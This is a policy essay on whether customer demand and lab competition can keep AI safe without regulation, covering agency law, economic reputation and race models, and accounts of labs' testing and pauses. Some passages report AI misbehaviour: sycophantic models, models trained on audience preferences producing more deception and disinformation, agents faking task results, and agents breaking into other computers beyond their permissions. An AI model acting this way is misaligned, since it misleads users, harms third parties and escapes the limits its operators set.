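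The FCC does not seem to have gone much further. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The list included no action by the FCC.

If the FCC replaced stricter state laws with a disclosure standard, it would in effect be predicting that buyers with the right information need little other protection. A court might never reach that prediction, because it would first ask whether the FCC has any authority over AI. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, told senators that its authority was "very dubious". Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia agreed in *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado,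 Connecticut, Delaware* (2025). They argued that AI is an information service, which the FCC cannot regulate, and quoted the holding in Mozilla that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate. They also cited State Farm, because the FCC had identified no actual effect of state AI laws on telecommunications. INCOMPAS, a trade association, defended the inquiry as "targeted" because it would not regulate AI models in general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

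The FTC has a stronger legal position because it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI, which was still only a proposal in late November. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would consider it deceptive for a company to steer a model's answers toward goals that users did not ask for and would not expect, unless the company prominently disclosed this. The FTC (2026) says state laws that required such steering could be "impliedly preempted".

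The statement is therefore more about honesty than safety. It does not predict that customers will reject dangerous models, but it does rest on a claim about what customers expect, which Arnold & Porter considers contestable. A nonbinding policy statement is usually not a final decision, so a court might not examine the claim until the FTC used it against a company or somebody invoked it against a state law.

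The FTC could make a market prediction when it decides whether a practice is unfair. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If the FTC thought that users could easily switch to a safer chatbot, it might conclude that they could avoid the injury and decline to act. Heckler would make that decision very hard to challenge. For now, though, the FTC is taking action. Baker Botts reports that the agency's chairman has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

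Agencies that regulate particular products have clearer safety duties. The highway safety agency from State Farm could predict that carmakers will test their self-driving software properly, and the Food and Drug Administration could predict the same of companies that make diagnostic software. A statute requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on an industry's voluntary standards if compliance would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. None of these agencies has a general duty to keep frontier models safe, so the most demanding precedents apply to some uses of AI but hardly at all to the release of the models themselves.

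Congress could change that, or settle the question without the agencies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress removed state rules this way, no court would require it to show empirically that the market would fill the gap.

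### Britain and the European Union

British courts apply a similar test. In the Tameside case of 1976, the education secretary tried to stop a newly elected council from keeping its selective grammar schools. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a minister has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Later judges have largely let ministers decide how much to find out, and they intervene only if no reasonable minister could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A British regulator that relied on market incentives for AI safety without asking the labs anything might lose on this ground, but it probably would not need the sort of proof that the D.C. Circuit demanded from FERC. Parliament could adopt the same policy by statute without any inquiry.

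European Union law starts from the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have established whether it is real or how large it is. In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate danger to people. The court required a scientific assessment and ruled out measures against a purely hypothetical risk. Jensen Huang would presumably welcome that limit, but he would also make authorities wait for actual harm, which the court did not require.

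The principle usually helps regulators who want to act and seldom forces reluctant ones to write a rule, but it can count against a decision to let a product onto the market. In 2007, the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the European Commission had not properly assessed evidence of a link to Parkinson's disease. EU legislation required the Commission to be satisfied that the product was safe before approving it. If a regulator had no such duty to approve AI models before release, a court would have much less to annul.

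## Whether buyers reward safer AI models

An agency that expects customers to keep AI safe is relying on labs to protect their reputations. Whether this works depends on how much a lab earns from its reputation and on whether buyers can tell which models are safer.

### The reputation condition

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when sellers would keep their promises about quality if no court could enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that buyers know who made each product and tell one another at once when a seller cheats. Even these buyers cannot keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because a seller that makes no profit on honest work loses nothing when its customers leave.

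Buyers therefore have to pay a premium for quality. Suppose an honest seller earns a premium of π a year, the interest rate is r, and cutting quality would bring the seller a one-time gain of S. A premium of π a year forever is worth π/r today, so the seller keeps quality up when

π / r > S

Suppose a company sells law firms a drafting chatbot and earns a premium of $1 million a year because the chatbot is accurate. At an interest rate of 10%, those future premiums are worth $10 million today. If skipping a round of testing would save $4 million but the law firms would find out and leave, the company does better by testing.

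In 1776, Adam Smith similarly argued that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers in other trades because customers trusted them with precious metals.

Labs may satisfy this condition better than many firms. Klein and Leffler compare the price only with costs that a seller could recover by closing down, and a lab cannot recover what it spent on training a model or advertising its name. A lab can therefore have a lot to lose even if it has never made a profit.

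### When buyers can't judge safety

Klein and Leffler's buyers are buying what economists call an experience good, whose quality they cannot see before they buy but learn by using it. Much of AI safety is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. A law firm that has used a chatbot for a year knows whether it is slow, but probably doesn't know whether the underlying model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

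If buyers discover a cut in quality with probability d, the seller expects to lose only that fraction of its future premiums, and the condition becomes

d × π / r > S

In the law firm example, a 30% chance of discovery reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $3 million, so the company skips the $4 million round of testing. Buyers could restore the incentive to test by paying a premium of more than $1.33 million a year. But if the chance of discovery were 1%, the premium would have to exceed $40 million a year, and few buyers would pay that much for a quality they cannot see.

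Klein and Leffler mention other weaknesses. If customers forget about the cheating, or new customers haven't heard about it, the necessary premium rises. If buyers don't know which firm made the product, the damage to a careless firm's reputation spreads over the whole industry. This can easily happen with AI, because many people use a lab's model inside another company's product.

### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

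*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one model provider, such as a lab, sells access to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency would lose some reputation or pay a penalty. The provider would lose nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

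The companies move in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm separately bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and consumer demand sets their prices.

At each step, the companies maximize their profits and anticipate the later steps.

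For each unit a firm sells, the accidents that more training could prevent cost it

b / n^β

where n is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, measured in training examples. The number b sets the size of the accident penalty, and β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. Tsoy takes the shape of this formula from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its training data grow. The provider's examples count for less than the firm's own because they are less relevant to the firm's business. With one plausible setting, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of the travel agency's.

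A firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If each example costs λ, and A is the amount of profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one, the last worthwhile example satisfies βbA / n^(β+1) = λ. The firm's chosen safety level is therefore

n = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, b times A is $10 million, and an example costs $10. The firm chooses √1,000,000, or 1,000 examples. It spends $10,000 on examples and loses $10,000 to preventable accidents. If a regulator doubles the accident penalty, the firm chooses √2,000,000, or about 1,414 examples. That is 41% more examples, but preventable accidents fall by only 29%. The regulator would have to quadruple the penalty to halve preventable accidents.

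The provider's work partly replaces the firm's. If the provider's training equals 600 of the firm's examples, the firm adds only 400. If the provider raises its contribution to 800, the firm adds only 200, and the chatbot is no safer than before. The provider makes the chatbot safer only when its contribution exceeds 1,000.

### How competition affects safety in the model

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their combined profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores the profits they lose. For example, if five firms sell fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, the formulas imply that each firm chooses about 1.9 times the safety level that would maximize their combined profits.

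However, adding more competitors can make products less safe. Each firm then sells less and earns less, so it gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because the firms keep part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, has the same bargaining power as each firm, and sells to firms that are still adding their own training. Under the same plausible assumption about the value of its examples, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize everyone's combined profits. The firms would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone, and none pays for the benefit to the others.

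Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which an appendix adds. These results alone therefore don't show that safety can be left to the market, even for firms that sell to the public. In the example with five firms, each firm's safety level is about 9% above the level that would be best if we ignored that harm. Once uncompensated preventable harm exceeds about 22% of the firms' own preventable accident costs, the firms invest too little in safety. Harm to strangers would count in the same way.

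The most important limit of Tsoy's model is that it excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which happen often enough for a firm to estimate their cost and train against them. A firm cannot do this for a disaster that has never happened. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let any of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

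The penalty b also includes only the harm that the travel agency itself bears. If that is a small share of the total harm, the agency chooses little safety however hard it competes.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a regulator who tries to improve on the market by adding a mild safety rule for companies that sell AI products to the public can reduce safety.

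In the simplest version of the model, a provider and one firm first agree on how to split their revenue. The provider then brings the technology to some level of safety, and the firm can add more. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5.

If the regulator requires the firm to reach 0.49, safety falls to that level from the 0.5 that the market reaches without a rule. The provider knows that the firm must reach 0.49 even without help, so it stops investing in safety. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the firm's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005 because it now pays for everything. A weaker rule can lower safety further, to 0.4 if the floor is 0.4. Without any rule, the provider would keep investing, because the firm alone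 would stop at 0.25 and there would be less revenue to share.

Rules that bind both companies can work much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the firm has to reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would like to promise this much investment, but without a rule the firm would break its promise once the provider had done its part, so a lab that asks for regulation may sincerely want it.

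In Tsoy's model, a safety floor below the level firms already choose has no effect and a higher one raises safety, so weak rules do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much to invest, so it can leave the work to the firm. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fee after it has trained the AI model, and firms will pay less if it has left them more work.

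A lab that trains a model and then sets its price is closer to Tsoy's provider, while a lab that agrees to share revenue with a partner before training is closer to the provider in Laufer and colleagues. A government that regulates AI only through existing rules for particular industries should find out which arrangement is more common, because those rules mostly apply to the firms that use the models.

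### What large buyers ask for

Businesses should be better than consumers at rewarding safety. They can test a model for months before signing a contract, and they employ people to look for problems. But most of their contracts are private, so much of the evidence about their requirements comes from their advisers.

In TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe says that the leading platforms are roughly equivalent for most users, so companies choose based on cost, the difficulty of switching, and risk. Another adviser, Dion Hinchliffe, says that chief information officers want vendors whose principles will survive political pressure. Neither describes buyers comparing safety test results.

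Companies also want a service that keeps working. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled the models. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* quotes security specialists who advise companies to build systems that let them replace one model with another. Such systems would make it easier to leave a lab after an accident, but also easier to leave a careful lab for a cheaper one, which would reduce the premium that a careful lab can charge.

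Some of the demand for safety exists only because of regulation. In 2011, for example, the Federal Reserve told banks to validate the models they bought from vendors as well as the ones they built. A regulator that counts careful banks as evidence that buyers will demand safety without regulation may be seeing the effect of another regulator's guidance.

The federal government's requirements are easier to see, and they don't always favor limits on how AI is used. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon tried to remove those limits in early 2026, but Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary designated the company a supply chain risk, according to TechTarget.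 A court temporarily halted the designation in March, as Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reported.

In this case, a very large customer punished a lab for limits that mainly protected other people. The comparison with OpenAI is less clear, because OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later and said it had secured the same limits.

### Customers who switched

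Many consumers took Anthropic's side. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that day, and on March 2, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the movement as a boycott.

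But these percentages are a poor measure of how many customers OpenAI lost. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen only about 2% from the previous week, and that its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

Paying customers matter more to the reputation condition. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of those who had not. The gap may have nothing to do with the Pentagon, because people who pay for two services are more likely to drop one.

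Claude was also gaining customers before the dispute. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, and Transformer gives much of the credit to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. In March, OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts.

The best evidence on how customers ordinarily switch AI providers comes from a study of American card payments by Mark Egan and three colleagues, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. They estimated that 20% to 45% of paying customers remain after a year, depending on the provider. Customers switched more often around the release of major new models, and they seemed quite sensitive to price. The data don't show why anyone left, but the timing suggests that many wanted a more capable model. The study covers only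 people who pay for AI by card, who made up 2.9% of the consumers in its main sample in April 2026, and it leaves out businesses with enterprise accounts. PNC Bank data reported by CBS News similarly show that the average AI subscription lasts seven months.

The reputation mechanism can work despite high customer turnover. In Klein and Leffler's model, it works even though buyers choose at random among honest sellers each time, because every buyer knows which sellers have cheated. For AI labs, the mechanism depends on whether the customers a lab would otherwise have won next year learn of its bad reputation. Sensitivity to price is a bigger problem, because it limits the premium a lab can charge for a good reputation.

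The boycott also shows that customers' attention can be selective. On February 24, four days before Claude reached first place, Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. Customers who cared about safety in general might have held this against Anthropic. Most of them had probably not heard about the decision, whereas the Pentagon dispute was in the headlines.

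### Users who like being flattered

Customers sometimes prefer the less safe product even when they can see how it behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. It later said that users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery, and so many users objected that the company soon restored access for paying customers. But when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

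Two experiments suggest that the preference is more widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

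A higher chance of discovery would not solve this problem. The users had seen the answers and wanted more of them, so a lab that made its model less flattering might lose customers. The answers also harmed the other person in the conflict, who had no say in which model the user chose.

### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on audience preferences. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024.

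Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. For each person, it compared pairs of messages, explained what the person thought, and chose the message that person preferred. El and Zou then trained the writer models in two ways. One method taught a model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, a larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with the original facts and looked for harmful content.

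The results below are for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that misrepresented the product or, in elections and on social media, contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
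| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of unsafe behavior.

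The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more uniform than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of messages to 2.6%. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by personality, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

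El and Zou checked their simulated audience against real people in only one case, and the results were close. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

However, neither audience experienced the consequences of its choice. A real customer who wanted silicone would find out what the watch case was made of when it arrived, and might return it and avoid the seller. The experiment therefore measures the temptation to cheat, which is S in the reputation condition, but not the future sales lost by cheating. It is better evidence about election posts, because a voter may never learn that a claim was false.

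### Reliability and the protection of other people

People who say that customers want safe AI may mean that customers want a reliable product or one that protects other people. There is much stronger evidence that they want reliability. A company whose agent deletes its files or fakes the results of a task bears the loss itself, so it has a reason to pay for a better agent. Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that labs will fall behind if they neglect alignment is most convincing for failures like these. Published figures on how often agents cheat could help buyers compare agents.

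Customers who care only about themselves sometimes pay for other people's safety too, because the same improvement protects both. If a lab trains a chatbot to state eviction law correctly, both landlords and tenants benefit. An agent that stays within its permissions is less likely to damage its owner's files and less likely to break into a stranger's computer, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

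But other safeguards make the product worse for the customer who triggers them. The landlord who wants an unlawful eviction notice would pay less for a chatbot that refuses to write it, so the reputation condition fails even if he can see exactly how each chatbot behaves. The travel agency's market is different because the agency may lose business or pay a penalty if its chatbot mistreats someone.

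Some customers care about strangers, as the boycott of ChatGPT showed. They could act on that concern because the dispute was public and easy to understand, and because they could leave with little trouble. They would find it much harder to reward a lab for refusing to help with a cyberattack, because most customers never ask for such help and so never see the refusal. The few who do ask will look for another model that will help.

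## Whether competition between labs pushes them to release too early

Competition makes labs more careful when customers compare finished products, but less careful when customers choose whichever lab releases first. Suppose two labs each have half of a $20 million market for chatbots that draft documents for law firms, and another month of testing would cost a lab $1 million. If law firms compare error rates before they sign, and the tested chatbot would win 60% of the market, the extra month adds $2 million in sales, so the lab tests. But if law firms sign up with whoever first offers a new feature, the lab could lose its whole $10 million by waiting, so it releases without the extra testing.

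In Tsoy's model, competing firms invest more in safety than they would jointly choose. They all start selling at the same time, so none of them can gain by being early. Real labs compete in this way too, but they also compete to release first.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the first kind of competition a "Race to the Top". When researchers join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Amodei also concedes that the mechanism works best for the leading lab, and that a lab speeds up the whole field by staying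 ahead.

Jensen Huang's view that a lab can be both fast and safe is most plausible where customers and recruits can see the safety work. However, the advantage of being first may be growing, because labs now use their models to help build the next ones. A lab that is three months ahead can start using its better model for this work three months earlier. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this use of models as the main reason AI has advanced much faster since the summer.

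### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed the second kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

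Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount x. The cut raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than a rival's victory. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

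s = μ / (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With μ at 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of a disaster drops to zero, but five teams still face a 60% risk. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then helps a team more than cutting corners does.

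Knowing a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies know both capabilities, a leader ahead by 0.2 will choose a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could win by dropping most of its precautions. The average lead between two such teams is one-third, so the average chance of a disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds. So although buyers need information to reward safety, labs that watch each other's progress may race harder.

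The model leaves out customers, courts and any reward for coming second. An AI lab that comes second still has a business and gets another chance a few months later, so the model exaggerates the pressure on a lab about to release an ordinary chatbot. The model fits better if the winner of one round gets a lasting advantage in the next. It also understates the risk of a disaster in one respect, because it assumes that teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause, whereas a real lab bears only part of the harm.

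### Two labs that can test or release

A simpler example shows what would have to change for labs to stay cautious. Two labs have each finished a model and can either test it for three more months or release it now. The table gives their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with Lab A's profit first.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lab A releases now | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

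If B tests, A earns 8 by releasing and 6 by testing. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and 1 by testing. A therefore releases regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither lab would change alone, is for both to release. Each then earns 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

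Now suppose some customers would refuse to buy an untested model if they could wait for a tested one. Either lab's profit from releasing alone then falls from 8 to 5. A lab that expects its rival to test now does better by testing too, so if both labs are testing, neither has a reason to switch. But if each lab expects the other to release, both still release, because releasing then earns 3 and testing earns 1. With these numbers, a lab should test only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will.

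Customers can't easily end the equilibrium in which both labs release untested models, because there is no tested model to switch to. Damages can end it. Suppose a lab expects to pay 3 in damages for releasing early, whatever its rival does. Releasing early then earns it 5 after damages if its rival tests and 0 if its rival also releases early. Testing earns it 6 in the first case and 1 in the second, so both labs test.

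Anthropic's stated position makes more sense in the second version of the game, where caution can be stable, than in the first, the prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would break that promise once its rivals had stopped. In the second version, the promise is credible, and outside checks help by making each lab more confident that the others will keep theirs.

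The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more elaborate model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. One of its four outcomes, "Trust", resembles the second version above because both sides prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. An agreement becomes less likely as the advantage of winning grows, so politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything make restraint harder.

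### Accounts of shortened testing

The best-known accounts of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. One employee said managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

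In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, after giving them months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. A person who had tested GPT-4, an older model, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

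The sources were mostly anonymous, and the number of days is a crude measure of how thorough testing was, since automated tests can cover in an afternoon what once took weeks. But automation doesn't obviously replace the time people need to think of new ways for a model to go wrong. These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI worked to deadlines that some of its own testers thought too tight, but they don't show how much harm, if any, longer tests would have prevented.

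### Clauses about careless rivals

Several labs publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they will use when a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

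The clause makes sense for a single lab. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan cyberattacks, a second model with the same abilities adds less danger than the first did. But if every lab had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them, since each would need to be only a little more careful than that developer. The requirement to announce the change at least gives a regulator a clear signal that competition is weakening safeguards.

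Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, but if the company used it, it also had to press the US government for regulation. Frontier Voices' *Competition* notes that Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped the core pledge of its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to Time, Anthropic promised in the new policy to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leader in the race model behaves in much the same way, because the size of its lead limits how cautious it can be.

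OpenAI's charter, by contrast, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. In the race model, this promise lowers enmity. But OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, and a company could easily persuade itself that none do.

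### Models that labs held back

Labs sometimes hold models back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It withheld the model from general sale and gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

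Anthropic presumably lost sales by doing this, but perhaps fewer than it seems. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the White House later asked Anthropic not to give more customers access. One reported worry was that the company lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government. A lab that can't serve many more customers gives up little by turning them away. The decision shows that a leading lab will hold back a dangerous model at first, but it is weaker evidence of what a lab would do if it had plenty of chips, a close rival and no such request from the White House.

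The government was responsible for the next restrictions, the suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June and a delay in the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a regulator can't count either as a success for market incentives. OpenAI did pause some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but that was a response to an accident.

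Anthropic's announcement of November 30 is better evidence of voluntary restraint. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

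The first payoff table explains this decision only if Anthropic values something besides profit or expects the delay to pay for itself. The race model can explain it because a lab that is ahead can give up part of its lead to improve safety. It isn't clear that other labs also delayed releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If rivals overtake Anthropic during the delay, its next decision will be a harder test of its willingness to delay.

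Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz seems right that the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

### What the labs say about competition

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 soon signed it. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

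The signers said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and he had talked to White House officials about the need for slower development.

In September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
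2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. For the second, Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier labs would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He had already proposed binding tests in June.

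This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who face the incentives they describe, and because it is an embarrassing admission. Critics and plaintiffs can quote a company that says competition makes its industry less safe. Under State Farm, an American agency that relied on the market would also have to explain why it understood the labs' incentives better than the labs do.

However, the signers were mostly talking about how fast labs develop the most powerful models, not how well they test each product. Someone could agree with everything they said and still trust customers to punish a lab for an unreliable chatbot. The labs may also have another reason to ask for rules.

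### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez of Cohere agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares Amodei's plan with the American system for rating bonds. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms a special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. By his account, there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites a 1985 exemption from European competition law, which carmakers sought by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars because cars are complex and safety-critical.

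David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow (Fortune, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. If all the labs slowed down together, Anthropic might keep its lead for longer.

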